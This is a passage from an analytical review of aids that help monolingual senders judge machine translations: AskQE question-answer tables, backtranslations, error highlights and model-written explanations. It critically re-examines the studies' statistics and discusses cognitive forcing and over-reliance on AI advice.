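| Question | Answer from the source | Backtranslation: "Take this medicine with alcohol." | Backtranslation: "Do not take this medicine with alcohol on an empty stomach." |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can you take this medicine with alcohol? | No | Yes | No |
| What should you not take with this medicine? | Alcohol | Alcohol | Alcohol |

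The first question exposes the lost negation, but neither question exposes the added condition "en ayunas" ("on an empty stomach"). A patient who reads it might conclude that alcohol is fine after a meal. The source doesn't mention food, so the model has no basis for generating a question about it. The sender would notice the addition only if the model happened to include it in an answer.

Ki, Duh and Carpuat tried several ways to measure the similarity of two answers. Their main one counts shared words:

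word overlap = 2 × shared words ÷ total words in both answers

The score for the translation is the mean over all questions:

AskQE score = sum of answer similarities ÷ number of questions

The lost negation scores (0 + 1) ÷ 2, or 0.5, and the added condition scores a perfect 1. A longer instruction would weaken the warning, because four more questions with matching answers would raise the lost negation's score to 5 ÷ 6, or 0.83, even though the translation would be just as dangerous.

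### Planted errors and natural ones

For the first test, the researchers took 971 English sentences from COVID-19 articles, announcements and medical conversations, along with human translations into Spanish, French, Hindi, Tagalog and Chinese. GPT-4o then planted eight kinds of error in the translations. These are the average word-overlap scores across the five languages:

| Planted error | Severity | AskQE score |
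|---|---|---|
| Misspelling | Minor | 0.815 |
| Changed word order | Minor | 0.805 |
| Synonym | Minor | 0.801 |
| Changed intensity, such as "very high" for "high" | Minor | 0.795 |
| Harmless addition | Minor | 0.788 |
| Harmful addition | Critical | 0.785 |
| Omission | Critical | 0.708 |
| Altered meaning | Critical | 0.496 |

AskQE most clearly detects altered meanings, which include reversed negations, such as the lost "no" in the medicine instruction, and opposite words. Omissions score somewhat lower than minor errors. Harmful additions score almost the same as harmless ones, and slightly higher in French and Hindi. Ki, Duh and Carpuat list harmful additions among the errors that AskQE can detect, but these averages hardly support that.

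The results also somewhat overstate how well the method works, because the researchers tried 15 combinations of models and question-writing methods on these sentences and chose the best partly for how well it separated minor errors from critical ones.

For a more realistic test, they used BioMQM, a collection of biomedical texts in which professional translators had marked the errors made by translation systems. They tested 5,216 translations from English into German, Spanish, French, Russian and Chinese. The average score was 0.736 for translations with nothing worse than a "neutral" remark, 0.720 for those with minor errors, 0.700 for major errors and 0.688 for critical ones. Scores fell as errors got worse, but the gap between the best and worst groups was only 0.05, compared with 0.32 between misspellings and altered meanings in the first test.

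Part of the reason is that even nearly faultless translations lost a quarter of the score, probably because the backtranslation worded things differently, and this makes critical errors harder to distinguish. When AskQE compared the meanings of answers instead of their words, its correlation with the translators' judgments was 0.265, higher than for any other automatic score in the test. Ignoring ties, this correlation means that AskQE ranks two translations in the same order as the translators about 63% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

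### A simulated decision

The researchers also used a simulation without human participants to test whether the scores could support a decision to accept or reject a translation. A translation counted as acceptable if the professionals had marked its worst error as neutral or minor. For each automatic score, software fitted two overlapping bell curves to the results, one for high scores and one for low, and accepted the translations that were more likely to belong to the high group. Decision accuracy was the share of these decisions that agreed with the professionals' marks.

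| Basis for the decision | Decision accuracy |
|---|---|
| AskQE, word overlap | 75.75% |
| AskQE, threshold of five mismatched answers | 74.19% |
| Similarity of source and backtranslation | 68.85% |
| AskQE, threshold of three mismatched answers | 68.37% |
| AskQE, similarity of meaning | 63.77% |
| xCOMET, overall score | 63.77% |
| xCOMET, marked errors | 61.00% |
| MetricX, another quality estimation model | 59.57% |
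| AskQE, threshold of one mismatched answer | 42.16% |

AskQE scored highest, but the runner-up's score makes that result hard to interpret. The runner-up was a rule with a threshold of five mismatched answers. Translations had an average of 3.4 questions each, so few could reach that threshold, and the rule must have accepted almost all of them. It still scored 74.19% because most of the translations were acceptable.

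The breakdown of disagreements in *AskQE* supports the same conclusion. AskQE's word-overlap decision differed from the professionals' on the translations containing 138 of BioMQM's 141 critical errors and 2,102 of its 2,126 major errors. Based on the professionals' marks, the correct decision was to reject all of these translations, so AskQE must have accepted them. If the two sets of counts are comparable, AskQE missed nearly every critical error, and accepting every translation would have been about as accurate.

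Spelling mistakes account for about a third of the errors in these disagreements. A backtranslation can correct a misspelled word, so no question would reveal the mistake. But the disagreements also include 641 mistranslations, which are the errors a sender most needs to know about.

This is a serious problem for anyone using the average score as an automatic filter, but less so for a sender reading a table of questions and answers. A sender who sees "No" beside "Yes" can hold the message back, even if all the other answers match. The table can help only if at least one question concerns the error and the sender can tell the important mismatch from harmless ones.

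### Questions that nobody asks

Only 16% of AskQE's questions about the COVID-19 sentences asked whether something was true. At 3.4 questions per sentence, that is about one such question for every two sentences. Most of the others asked for quantities, definitions, causes or procedures.

Questions about numbers can sometimes reveal a reversed negation too. One source sentence gave the number of patients with underlying health conditions (2,692) and without them (4,470), and the altered Spanish version swapped the two groups. AskQE generated a question about how many patients had such conditions, and the answers were 2,692 from the source and 4,470 from the backtranslation. The medicine instruction contains no numbers, so catching its error depends on a well-chosen yes-or-no question.

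*Beyond BLEU* (Ranum, Fish and colleagues, 2026) takes a more systematic approach to evaluating translations from sign language into text. Its software lists nine types of content in a human reference translation, including quantities, times and negations, then writes multiple-choice questions about each item. The questions covered 89% of the reference's content words on one sign-language dataset, with about nine questions per sentence, and 95% on another, with about seven. AskQE generates fewer than half as many questions, so it probably leaves more of the content unchecked. But a sender would need longer to read a table with nine rows.

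The answers can also be wrong. A language model that knows about drug interactions might answer "No" to the alcohol question even when the backtranslation is "Take this medicine with alcohol." Ranum and colleagues guard against this by asking each question without any text and discarding the question if the model answers correctly. For the medicine instruction, this might remove the only question that exposes the error.

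Chance also affects whether a check finds an error. When Ranum and colleagues ran their software twice on the same texts, only about three-quarters of the questions were the same. This hardly affected the average scores over hundreds of sentences, but a sender has only one message, and the question that would reveal an error in it may appear in one run and not the next.

### Additions and changes of intensity

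AskQE can reveal an addition if the answer to a question about something else includes it. In one example, real-name registration for public transit cards became registration with a real name and address. The model had generated a question about what was mandatory for the cards, so the answer from the backtranslation included the address. A reader would find "on an empty stomach" this way only if the answer to a question about alcohol happened to include it.

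An obvious remedy is to give the model the translation before it writes the questions. It could then generate the question "When should you not take this medicine with alcohol?" The source gives no particular time, while the backtranslation gives "on an empty stomach". Fernandes and colleagues tested this idea with TREQA, a system for judging translated passages of literature. They measured how often TREQA and an expert preferred the same one of two English translations.

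Without a human reference translation, GPT-4o agreed with the experts 44% of the time when it wrote questions from the source alone and 57% when it also saw the translations. With the same change, agreement for Qwen2.5 72B, an open model, fell from 58% to 47%. There were only 180 comparisons, and random guessing would agree with the experts 50% of the time, so it is unclear whether showing a model the translations helps.

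Showing the models the translations also caused problems. Some questions repeated a translation's error as fact. The models tended to copy the "correct" answers from whichever translation came first, so the researchers had them answer again from the source or reference. A tool for senders would need the same precaution.

AskQE is also weak on changes of intensity, because they can leave the two answers nearly identical. When "high blood pressure" became "very high blood pressure", the answers shared three words and had an overlap of 0.86. A display that treats nearly identical answers as matching could hide this difference. The researchers classify these changes as minor, but a patient with moderately high blood pressure might decide that a warning about "very high" blood pressure does not apply.

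### Different words, same meaning

Word overlap can also penalise a harmless difference more than a dangerous one. Two Spanish examples in *AskQE* illustrate this:

| Change in the translation | Answers from the source | Answers from the backtranslation | Mean word overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synonyms (harmless) | "Wash your hands"; "Throw it away" | "Clean your hands"; "Discard it" | 0.53 |
| Lower limit of a range left out (critical) | The full range (26.4 to 31.7 kilobases), then its lower limit, then its upper limit | The upper limit (31.7 kilobases) all three times | 0.72 |

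A filter based on this score would reject the harmless translation before the wrong one. A person comparing the answers could easily tell which translation is wrong, because "throw it away" and "discard it" mean the same thing, while 26.4 and 31.7 are different numbers.

Krubiński and colleagues had already met this problem in MTEQA. If the right answer is "Tchaikovsky", word overlap gives both "Tchaikovski" and "Beethoven" a score of zero. They switched to comparing letters, which gives partial credit for a different spelling. Comparing meanings also allows for synonyms, but in the AskQE simulation it lowered decision accuracy from 75.75% to 63.77%. The more accurate rule was so lenient, however, that this result does not prove that comparing meanings is worse for catching critical errors.

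Multiple-choice questions avoid most of the problem, because the model only has to pick the same option from both texts. Ranum and colleagues also include the option "not stated", so the model doesn't have to guess when information is missing. In a test on pairs of English sentences, genuine paraphrases scored 95%. Pairs with nearly the same words but different meanings still scored 56%, because only one or two details had changed and most questions had the same answer. Even with multiple-choice answers, an average score can hide a single dangerous difference.

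### Errors that disappear before the first question

AskQE cannot detect an error that the backtranslation hides, but Ki, Duh and Carpuat argue that a high-quality backtranslation system is unlikely to hide errors. At worst, they say, it adds new ones, which makes the method overly cautious.

The AskQE paper tested whether the planted errors survived backtranslation. GPT-4 received the correct translation, the altered one and the backtranslation, and judged whether the error was still identifiable. It was in 88% of cases for harmful additions, 87% for omissions and 90% for altered meanings. Backtranslation therefore hid 10% to 13% of critical errors before AskQE could check for them, and 17% of omissions in Tagalog.

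Hidden errors are therefore a minority, but they are too common to support the claim that excessive caution is the worst outcome. GPT-4 also had an easier task than a sender, because it was given the correct translation and told which error to look for. A better return system does not always help either. The model in Oksanen's test hid more errors after training improved its English.

Both the backtranslation and the choice of questions can cause errors to be missed. If 90% of critical errors still show in the backtranslation and the questions cover 90% of those, the table can reveal at most 81% of critical errors. This assumes the two kinds of failure are unrelated, and 90% coverage is probably generous for three or four questions.

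Software could instead answer the questions directly from the Spanish. When Ki, Duh and Carpuat tried this, the method barely distinguished misspellings from altered meanings. Average similarity scores were 0.26 for misspellings and 0.23 for altered meanings, compared with 0.92 and 0.76 with backtranslation. However, the direct method compared English answers with Spanish ones, so the difference in language may explain the low scores more than the answers themselves do.

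Fernandes and colleagues avoid that mismatch by having the model read a foreign text and answer in English. Their open model was less accurate at this than at answering from English text, so it would introduce its own mistakes. But for the medicine instruction, it would at least work directly from "Tome este medicamento con alcohol", not from a translation back into English that could restore the missing "not".

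## Which of the four aids worked best when they were compared directly?

In the tests of AskQE, software accepted or rejected the translations, so nobody had to read a question-answer table and act on it. Ki and colleagues gave the tables to people who had to decide whether to share a translation, and gave other people highlights, explanations or backtranslations for the same sentences. Backtranslation improved decisions slightly more than the tables did. The group with the tables made the right decision most often, but it was already ahead before it saw them.

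### The experiment

The researchers recruited English speakers through Prolific, an online platform for paid studies. They invited only people who could read long and difficult English texts and who knew at most some words and very simple sentences in Spanish. Of the 73 who took part, one failed both attention checks. That left 72 people, or 18 for each aid.

Participants judged whether 20 translations of COVID-19 guidance were safe to share with a Spanish-speaking neighbour, first without help and then with one of the aids. Everyone saw the same 20, half of which were safe. Each participant earned $5, plus $2 if more than 70% of their decisions were right. The bonus counted sharing a bad translation and rejecting a safe one as equal errors, so nobody earned more by being especially careful about bad translations.

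xCOMET-XXL supplied the highlights on the Spanish text, and Google Translate supplied the backtranslations. Llama 3 70B wrote both the explanations and the tables, which showed matching answers in orange and differing ones in blue. Any difference between those two groups is therefore not due to one having a better language model.

### Accuracy before and after feedback

Without help, participants were right 62% of the time. They approved 73% of the good translations but held back only 51% of the bad ones, so they would have sent about half of the messages that needed review. Their confidence did little to indicate when they were wrong. On the bad translations, the confidence-weighted score was 0.024, which means confident mistakes cancelled out almost all the confident successes.

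Many participants also knew a little Spanish. Their average self-rating was 1.83, on a scale where 1 means no words and 2 means some words and very simple sentences. If nobody chose a higher level, about five in six knew some Spanish. Senders checking a Chinese or Somali translation would have less knowledge of the language to help them.

| Aid | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Gain | Weighted score before | Weighted score after | Gain |
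|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error highlights | 0.593 | 0.647 | 0.054 | 0.156 | 0.239 | 0.083 |
| Model-written explanation | 0.634 | 0.693 | 0.059 | 0.232 | 0.353 | 0.121 |
| Backtranslation | 0.603 | 0.716 | 0.113 | 0.188 | 0.388 | 0.200 |
| Question-answer table | 0.659 | 0.765 | 0.106 | 0.282 | 0.488 | 0.206 |

The paper reports accuracy gains as percentages of the starting value, which makes them look larger than they would in percentage points. The 18.7% gain for backtranslation, for example, is 11.3 percentage points.

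The people who used the tables had the highest final scores, but they were already the most accurate before they saw a table. They started 5.6 points ahead of the backtranslation group and finished 4.9 points ahead, so they had that entire lead before anyone saw an aid. Their head start also accounts for more than half of their final lead over the highlights group and about a third of their lead over the explanations group. Ki and colleagues found no significant difference in starting accuracy between the groups, which suggests that the head start was luck, but it still inflates the tables' advantage in final scores.

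The two implicit aids improved accuracy about twice as much as the two explicit aids, highlights and explanations, which helped a little, if at all. According to the paper, every aid except highlights significantly improved accuracy. But the gains from highlights and explanations differed by only half a percentage point, with explanations just passing the usual threshold for significance and highlights just missing it.

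Ki and colleagues also conclude that feedback improved how well people placed their confidence more than it improved accuracy alone, since the weighted score rose by 0.153 on average and accuracy by 0.083. But accuracy runs from 0 to 1 and the weighted score from −1 to 1, so the same improvement looks bigger on the second scale. If everyone had rated their confidence as 4 out of 5 throughout, the rise in accuracy alone would have raised the weighted score by 0.133. Most of the 0.153 increase may therefore come from more correct decisions rather than better-placed confidence.

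### Did a second look help?

People might judge translations better the second time because they have already seen the sentences. Mehandru and colleagues' study of doctors had no group that could rule this out. Ki and colleagues later recruited 18 more people to judge the same 20 translations twice without any aid. Their accuracy hardly changed (0.613 to 0.605), and neither did their weighted score (0.182 to 0.172), so a second look does not explain the gains from backtranslation and tables.

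The researchers report that this control group ended significantly below every group with an aid. The published figures don't support that for highlights, where the gap in accuracy was 0.042 and its standard error, a measure of how much the gap could vary by chance, was about 0.045.

Participants with an aid took a median of 15 minutes, compared with 12.5 minutes for the control group, which had no aid. The difference is about seven or eight seconds per translation, which few senders would mind. The control group reported the highest mental burden, averaging 5.83 on a scale from 1 to 7.

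### Bad translations and good ones

The next table separates the final decisions on good translations from those on bad ones, because overall accuracy does not show the result that matters most to someone worried about critical errors.

| Aid | Accuracy on good translations | Accuracy on bad translations | Weighted score, good | Weighted score, bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (all groups, before feedback) | 0.733 | 0.509 | 0.402 | 0.024 |
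| Error highlights | 0.753 | 0.546 | 0.415 | 0.069 |
| Model-written explanation | 0.709 | 0.681 | 0.380 | 0.323 |
| Backtranslation | 0.805 | 0.622 | 0.566 | 0.210 |
| Question-answer table | 0.848 | 0.687 | 0.649 | 0.335 |

On bad translations, explanations did almost exactly as well as tables, and better than backtranslation. Tables scored higher than explanations overall almost entirely because people with explanations held back good translations more often. On these figures, a sender who cares only about not sending something harmful would have no reason to prefer a table to an explanation.

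The advantage of explanations over backtranslation on bad translations is less certain. It is about six percentage points, which even a lenient statistical test would not distinguish from chance. The difference between tables and explanations on good translations is larger, at about 14 points, and harder to attribute to chance.

In the hospital study, backtranslation helped doctors catch dangerous errors but seemed to make them suspicious of good translations. In the Spanish experiment, by contrast, participants who used it raised few false alarms but approved more than a third of the bad translations. Differences between the texts probably explain much of this contrast. Google Translate had garbled some of the Chinese, and the backtranslated English was visibly odd. The Spanish sentences were well written and each had at most one planted flaw, so a backtranslation could read well and differ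 from the original by a single word.

### Decisions corrected and decisions spoiled

The researchers also published how many decisions changed in each direction, so readers can separate the mistakes an aid corrected from those it caused. Each group made 360 decisions before feedback and 360 after it. The percentages below are calculated from those counts.

| Aid | Misses corrected | Right decisions to hold back overturned | False alarms corrected | Right decisions to share overturned |
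|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error highlights | 29 of 95 (31%) | 16 of 83 (19%) | 23 of 49 (47%) | 20 of 133 (15%) |
| Model-written explanation | 45 of 85 (53%) | 17 of 95 (18%) | 24 of 49 (49%) | 31 of 131 (24%) |
| Backtranslation | 37 of 89 (42%) | 16 of 91 (18%) | 31 of 55 (56%) | 10 of 125 (8%) |
| Question-answer table | 39 of 83 (47%) | 12 of 98 (12%) | 29 of 40 (73%) | 16 of 139 (12%) |

The counts don't reproduce the published averages exactly. The largest discrepancy is for explanations on good translations, where the counts give an accuracy of 0.689 and the published average is 0.709. None of the discrepancies changes how the aids rank.

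Explanations led participants to correct the largest share of their initial misses, slightly more than half. But they also led participants to withdraw the largest share of the good translations they had rightly decided to share, almost a quarter. Misses in that group fell from 85 to 57, while false alarms rose from 49 to 56. Tables reduced both, with misses falling from 83 to 56 and false alarms from 40 to 27.

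Explanations helped partly by making people more cautious. The group that received them held back 144 translations before feedback and 179 after it. If people had picked the extra 35 at random from those they had approved, about 14 would have been bad. They actually approved 28 fewer bad translations, so the explanations did help them tell good from bad, but added caution alone could account for about half of the improvement. The backtranslation group held back 146 translations both times, but after feedback it approved 21 fewer bad translations and held back 21 fewer good ones. Backtranslations therefore helped people choose better without making them more cautious.

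Explanations ended with 11 fewer misses and 22 more false alarms than backtranslation, so the better choice depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. When half the translations in a set are bad, explanations are better if a miss does more than twice as much harm as a false alarm, which is almost certainly true for instructions about medicines. Tables had fewer false alarms than either and about as few misses as explanations, though their head start helped.

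Ki and colleagues summarise the same changes using looser definitions of over-reliance and under-reliance. They count a right decision that became wrong as over-reliance, and a wrong decision that stayed wrong as under-reliance.

| Aid | Over-reliance | Under-reliance | Decisions changed | Changes that were corrections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error highlights | 10.0% | 25.6% | 24% | 59% |
| Model-written explanation | 13.3% | 18.1% | 33% | 59% |
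| Backtranslation | 7.2% | 21.1% | 26% | 72% |
| Question-answer table | 7.8% | 15.3% | 27% | 71% |

Most people usually stuck to their first decision, whatever the aid. When they changed their minds, they were right about seven times in ten after seeing a backtranslation or a table, compared with about six in ten after seeing highlights or an explanation. The paper's conclusion that explicit feedback prompts more changes is true of explanations but not of highlights, which prompted the fewest changes.

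Participants with highlights, backtranslations or tables corrected false alarms more readily than misses. The difference was greatest for tables, where they corrected 73% of false alarms and 47% of misses. People were apparently more ready to accept a translation as safe when the answers in the table matched than to reject it when they didn't. Explanations were the exception, perhaps because a sentence that names an error is harder to overlook than one blue row among several orange ones in a table.

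### How secure is the ranking?

The paper reports that decisions made with tables were significantly more accurate than those made with highlights or explanations, but not than those made with backtranslation. It also reports no significant difference in accuracy between backtranslation and explanations. Even taken at face value, these results do not show that both implicit aids clearly worked better than both explicit ones.

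The tests themselves are also too generous. For the tables, the published standard error of the accuracy is 0.022, which is what the usual formula gives for 360 independent answers:

√(0.765 × 0.235 ÷ 360) = 0.022

But the 360 answers came from 18 people. Someone who knows a little more Spanish or reads more carefully will tend to do better on many of the 20 sentences, so 20 answers from one person carry less information than single answers from 20 people. Treating all 360 answers as independent makes chance differences look more meaningful than they are.

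An appendix gives much wider 95% confidence intervals, as would be expected if the researchers had first calculated one score per participant. The intervals are 0.565 to 0.730 for highlights, 0.631 to 0.756 for explanations and 0.683 to 0.847 for tables. The appendix gives the same interval for backtranslation as for tables, which must be a copying error because backtranslation's average of 0.716 is far from the middle of that interval.

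Overlapping intervals can still hide a real difference, but their widths allow a rough test. If tables and highlights worked equally well, a gap at least as large as the one observed would occur by chance about 4% of the time. For tables and explanations, the figure is about 15%, well above the conventional limit of 5%. With six possible pairs among the four aids, even the 4% result is modest evidence. Adjusting for the tables' head start, which these figures do not do, would further weaken the evidence for tables.

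The evidence for improvement within the two implicit groups is stronger. Participants corrected 68 wrong decisions with backtranslation and 68 with tables, while changing 26 and 28 right decisions to wrong ones. Differences this large are unlikely to be due to chance, even with so few people. The evidence for explanations is borderline, with 69 decisions corrected and 48 made wrong.

The choice of sentences also adds uncertainty, which more participants would not remove. There were only ten bad translations, and everyone in a group saw the same aid output for each. If the backtranslation hid the error in one of them and all 18 people approved it as a result, the group's accuracy on bad translations would fall by about seven points, which is more than the gap between backtranslation and explanations.

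### What participants thought of the aids

After the task, participants rated how much mental burden the aid involved, how helpful it was, and whether they would use it again. The researchers call the last rating "trust".

| Aid | Mental burden (1–7) | Helpfulness (1–5) | Would use again (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error highlights | 4.94 | 3.83 | 3.89 |
| Model-written explanation | 4.06 | 4.39 | 4.11 |
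| Backtranslation | 4.06 | 4.39 | 4.06 |
| Question-answer table | 4.00 | 4.39 | 4.22 |

Participants rated all the aids except highlights equally helpful, and the differences in ratings for future use and mental burden were tiny. According to the abstract, though, implicit feedback, especially tables, got the best ratings on all three measures. With 18 people in a group, the tables' lead over explanations on future use amounts to two participants choosing one step higher, and their lead on mental burden amounts to one participant choosing one step lower.

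Only the highlights stand out, and participants' comments explain why. One called it "useless" to learn that certain words were wrong but not what they meant. Another wrote, "I can't even judge how wrong/right the error detection is", and thought the highlights would help only people who already knew Spanish. Other participants liked knowing where the problems were. *Measuring User's Mental Models of Speech Translation in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) still tests marked error spans as one way of explaining a speech translation system to its users.

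Participants found explanations as helpful as tables and backtranslations, although explanations led them to abandon more correct decisions. One wrote approvingly, "Gave me the answers. I don't know Spanish". Someone with a table said, "If the statement is blue, I double check the phrase again", and another mentioned noticing small differences, such as "mild" in one answer and "severe" in the other. Satisfaction would be a poor guide for a company choosing between these aids, because people who relied on a wrong explanation could not tell that it was wrong.

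### Aids that were wrong half the time

Ki and colleagues chose the 20 sentences so that each aid would be misleading about as often as it was right. To do this, they estimated whether each aid implied that a translation should be shared or reviewed. They treated highlights as advice to seek a review if they included a major or critical error. For explanations, they asked the same language model to choose between sharing and review. For backtranslations and tables, they used automatic scores to sort the sentences into a safe group and an unsafe one, then checked the results by hand. By these estimates, the highlights and the tables were each right for 9 translations, the explanations for 10 and the backtranslations for 11.

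This selection makes the comparison fairer in one respect, because no aid won by having an easier set of sentences. But the experiment therefore does not show how well the aids would work at their natural accuracy. If one aid is usually right in practice and another is often wrong, bringing both down to about 50% removes the difference that would matter most to a sender.

Following the estimated verdicts would have made participants right 45% to 55% of the time, and all four groups did better than that. For backtranslations and tables, the estimates probably understate how useful the aid is, because an automatic score can miss a single mismatch that a person would notice.

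The estimate for explanations is easier to take literally because explanations give an actual assessment. Explanations from a model that was wrong about half of the translations still improved decisions by six points. That fits the fact-checking experiments, where explanations needed to be right only about a third of the time to be better than no help. People who listen to an explainer that is wrong half the time are bound to overturn some right decisions, so the high over-reliance rate of 13.3% reflects Llama 3's weaknesses on these sentences as much as a weakness of explanations in general.

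The models date from 2024 or earlier. Popov and colleagues have since shown that newer language models with careful prompts find far more severe errors than xCOMET does. Better models would presumably improve explanations and highlights most, because senders who use these aids rely directly on the model's assessment. Better questions might also improve the tables, but the tables would still miss any error that the backtranslation hides. The aids could therefore rank differently with current models than they did in the 2025 results.

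### Sentences that suited the tables

The bad translations contained six altered meanings, two omissions, one harmful addition and one changed intensifier. Of the good ones, five had no errors, two had a synonym, two had a changed word order and one had a misspelling. Nearly all of the errors that participants judged were artificial, rather than mistakes that a translation system had made by itself.

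This mixture favours question-answer tables, because AskQE detects altered meanings best and is weak on additions. The sentences also came from the collection that the same researchers had used to choose AskQE's models and question-writing method. A different aid could have won on a set with more additions, or with natural errors from a weaker language pair.

Ki and colleagues used only announcements and guidance about COVID-19, leaving out casual conversations and highly technical sentences. They note that their findings may not extend beyond English and Spanish. Both implicit aids depend on backtranslation, which is more reliable from Spanish than from Somali or Amharic. Highlights and explanations also have difficulties in less widely used languages, so it isn't clear which aids would be affected most.

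### The bad translations that got through

Even with the best aid, participants approved 31% of the bad translations, compared with 32% with explanations, 38% with backtranslation and 45% with highlights. The participants were attentive, had a financial incentive, knew that their task was to look for problems, and had nothing else to do.

On average, only four of the five bilingual annotators who set the right answers agreed that a bad translation needed review, so bilingual people would themselves have approved about a fifth of the bad translations. Senders should therefore be judged against 80% rather than 100%. The tables raised the share of bad translations that senders held back from 54% to 69%, somewhat more than half of the way to 80%.

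## Is it better to guide the user's own judgment than to give a verdict?

In the comparison of the four aids, backtranslations and question-answer tables improved senders' decisions about twice as much as highlights and explanations did. Ki and colleagues suggest that such implicit feedback may be especially effective because it leaves users in control of how they interpret the evidence and what they decide. If that is the reason, developers should give senders material to compare and let them judge the translation themselves, even when software could do it for them.

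The suggestion is one sentence in the paper's conclusion, which cites Savoldi and colleagues for support. They wrote a position paper and ran no experiment for it. They want users to show "critical agency rather than passive consumption", which includes knowing where machine translation fails and how to work around it, for example by writing short sentences. They also recommend warnings from quality estimation and research on explanations in words. Such warnings and explanations are explicit feedback, and Savoldi and colleagues don't rank implicit feedback above it.

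Users' reported preference for warnings over blocked translations is about who makes the final decision, not about whether guidance is better than a verdict. A warning is a verdict on the translation, so these users accepted a verdict but objected to software making the final decision for them. The finding is also about comfort, and people can prefer a design that leads them to worse decisions.

Liebling, Robertson and colleagues (2022), in *Opportunities for Human-centered Evaluation of Machine Translation Systems*, use "agency" to mean control over the output. Their example is a website that offers translations with different genders and lets the user pick one.

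In the Spanish experiment, every participant made the final decision on whether to share the text, whichever aid they had. Even the explanations included no advice on that decision. The groups differed only in how much interpretation the software had done for them.

### The case for evidence without a recommendation

One reason to leave the interpretation to senders is that they have information the software lacks. A sender may know that the neighbour has liver disease, or that the two of them will talk on the phone tomorrow. A label such as "most of the meaning retained" may be enough for a chat about the weather but useless for a message about an antibiotic dose.

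This argues against labels that have someone else's view of the stakes built in, but not against all explicit feedback. Suppose an aid gave a reliable probability that a translation contains a critical error. A sender should then have the message checked if

probability of a critical error > cost of a check ÷ harm from the error

If the harm from an error is 50 times the burden of a check, checking is worthwhile when the probability of an error is above 2%. If the harm is only twice the burden, the threshold is 50%. The probability is explicit feedback, but the sender still applies their own knowledge of the stakes.

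A second reason to guide users' judgment is that comparing two texts may make them think instead of simply agreeing with a verdict. Miller (2023), in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, makes this argument about decision aids in general. He imagines two friends with good judgment. Bluster always tells you the right decision and then justifies it. Prudence asks what you have in mind and gives you evidence for and against it. When Miller described them at a talk, only three of more than 100 people preferred Bluster, whose approach resembles most AI advice.

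Miller proposes tools that behave more like Prudence. His example is a tool for diagnosing skin lesions that narrows seven possible diseases to three. The doctor can pick one, such as basal cell carcinoma, and see that the lesion's colour and occasional bleeding support it while its asymmetric shape counts against it. Miller argues that a single recommendation makes people fixate on one option. Experts usually start with a hunch, and the good ones then look for evidence against it.

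The implicit translation aids only partly meet this standard. They supply evidence, but the sender cannot choose what to investigate. In a question-answer table, a language model chooses the questions. A tool closer to Miller's proposal would let senders type their own, such as "Does the Spanish still tell her *not* to drink?"

Miller intends the approach for infrequent decisions with medium or high stakes, where a person is accountable and has time to explore. He accepts that recommendations may be best for decisions at scale. He admits that evidence will probably take more effort to use, and that people who ignore explanations may ignore evidence too.

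*An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* (Kornowicz, 2024) tested part of the proposal with 375 people in Germany. Each participant read 20 facts about each of four individuals, such as age and whether they had a degree, and estimated the probability that the person earned more than the median income. The AI was a simple statistical model that classified 15 of the 20 individuals in the pool correctly. Its evidence consisted of the facts that raised or lowered its estimate.

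The scores below are Brier scores, the average squared difference between the estimated probability and the outcome (1 or 0). Lower is better, and someone who always answered 50% would score 0.25.

| Help from the AI | Brier score | Seconds per estimate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.200 | 41 |
| Recommendation | 0.173 | 41 |
| Evidence for and against | 0.185 | 56 |
| Recommendation and evidence | 0.201 | 57 |
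| Evidence for and against, on request | 0.230 | 52 |

The differences in score were not statistically significant, but the group with the most control over the evidence had the worst average. Only 57 of its 91 members opened both sides of the evidence every time. The evidence also didn't obviously make people think more. When participants described how they had decided, those without help mentioned three of the personal facts on average, and those with evidence on request mentioned 1.6.

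Four estimates per person is very little data, and bar charts of statistical contributions are harder to use than a sentence in plain English. Kornowicz also reports that a similar study from the same year, by Le and colleagues, found the opposite. Participants in that study sorted houses into price bands, and seeing evidence for several options without a recommendation improved their decisions without slowing them down.

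### Making people decide first

Delaying the advice is another way to make people think. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) showed 199 people photographs of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI suggested replacements with explanations, but it failed to recognise the right ingredient a quarter of the time.

Some participants saw the suggestion immediately. Others used one of three "cognitive forcing" designs, which made them decide before seeing the suggestion, wait 30 seconds for it, or click a button to get it. The table shows how often participants identified the ingredient to remove.

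| Meals | No AI | Immediate advice | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Those the AI got wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |

When the AI was wrong, forcing reduced the share of people who followed its advice from 64% to 48%. People in the forcing group still did much worse on these meals than people who had no AI. Overall accuracy didn't improve, so forcing must also have kept participants from using some good advice. The averages imply that, when the AI was right, accuracy was about 72% with immediate advice and 67% with forcing.

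Every participant in the Spanish experiment judged each translation before seeing an aid, which is one of these three forcing designs. This step guarded against over-reliance on the explanations, and an ordinary translation app would lack it. If an app showed the translation and the explanation together, senders might follow wrong explanations more often. But they might also skip comparing a backtranslation with their original text, so it's hard to predict whether the gap between the aids would grow or shrink.

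Buçinca and colleagues also found that people over-relied less when using designs they liked less and found more demanding. That pattern did not appear in the Spanish experiment, where senders liked tables and backtranslations about as much as explanations and reported almost the same mental burden with all three.

Forcing helps some people more than others. When the AI was wrong, people who enjoy demanding mental work chose both the right ingredient and its best replacement 11% of the time with forcing, compared with 2% with immediate advice. For everyone else, the rate rose from 3% to 6%, which could be due to chance. *Who Does What?* (2026), a study of the roles people give language models in decisions, cites research in which forcing made people more inclined to follow the machine, and mentions "alert fatigue" among physicians. A design that depends on the sender's effort may work worst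 when the sender is tired, such as a nurse at the end of a shift.

### Making the evidence easy to check

The third reason for implicit feedback is that senders can check it in their own language. The best support for this reason comes from *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022), although the AI in that study always gave a verdict. Vasconcelos and colleagues argue that people weigh the effort of checking an answer against the benefit of getting it right. On this view, an explanation should reduce over-reliance only if it makes checking much easier.

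In five studies, 731 people worked on mazes with four possible exits. A simulated AI named an exit and was right 80% of the time. Some participants also saw the AI's proposed path highlighted on the maze. If the exit was wrong, the path went through a wall.

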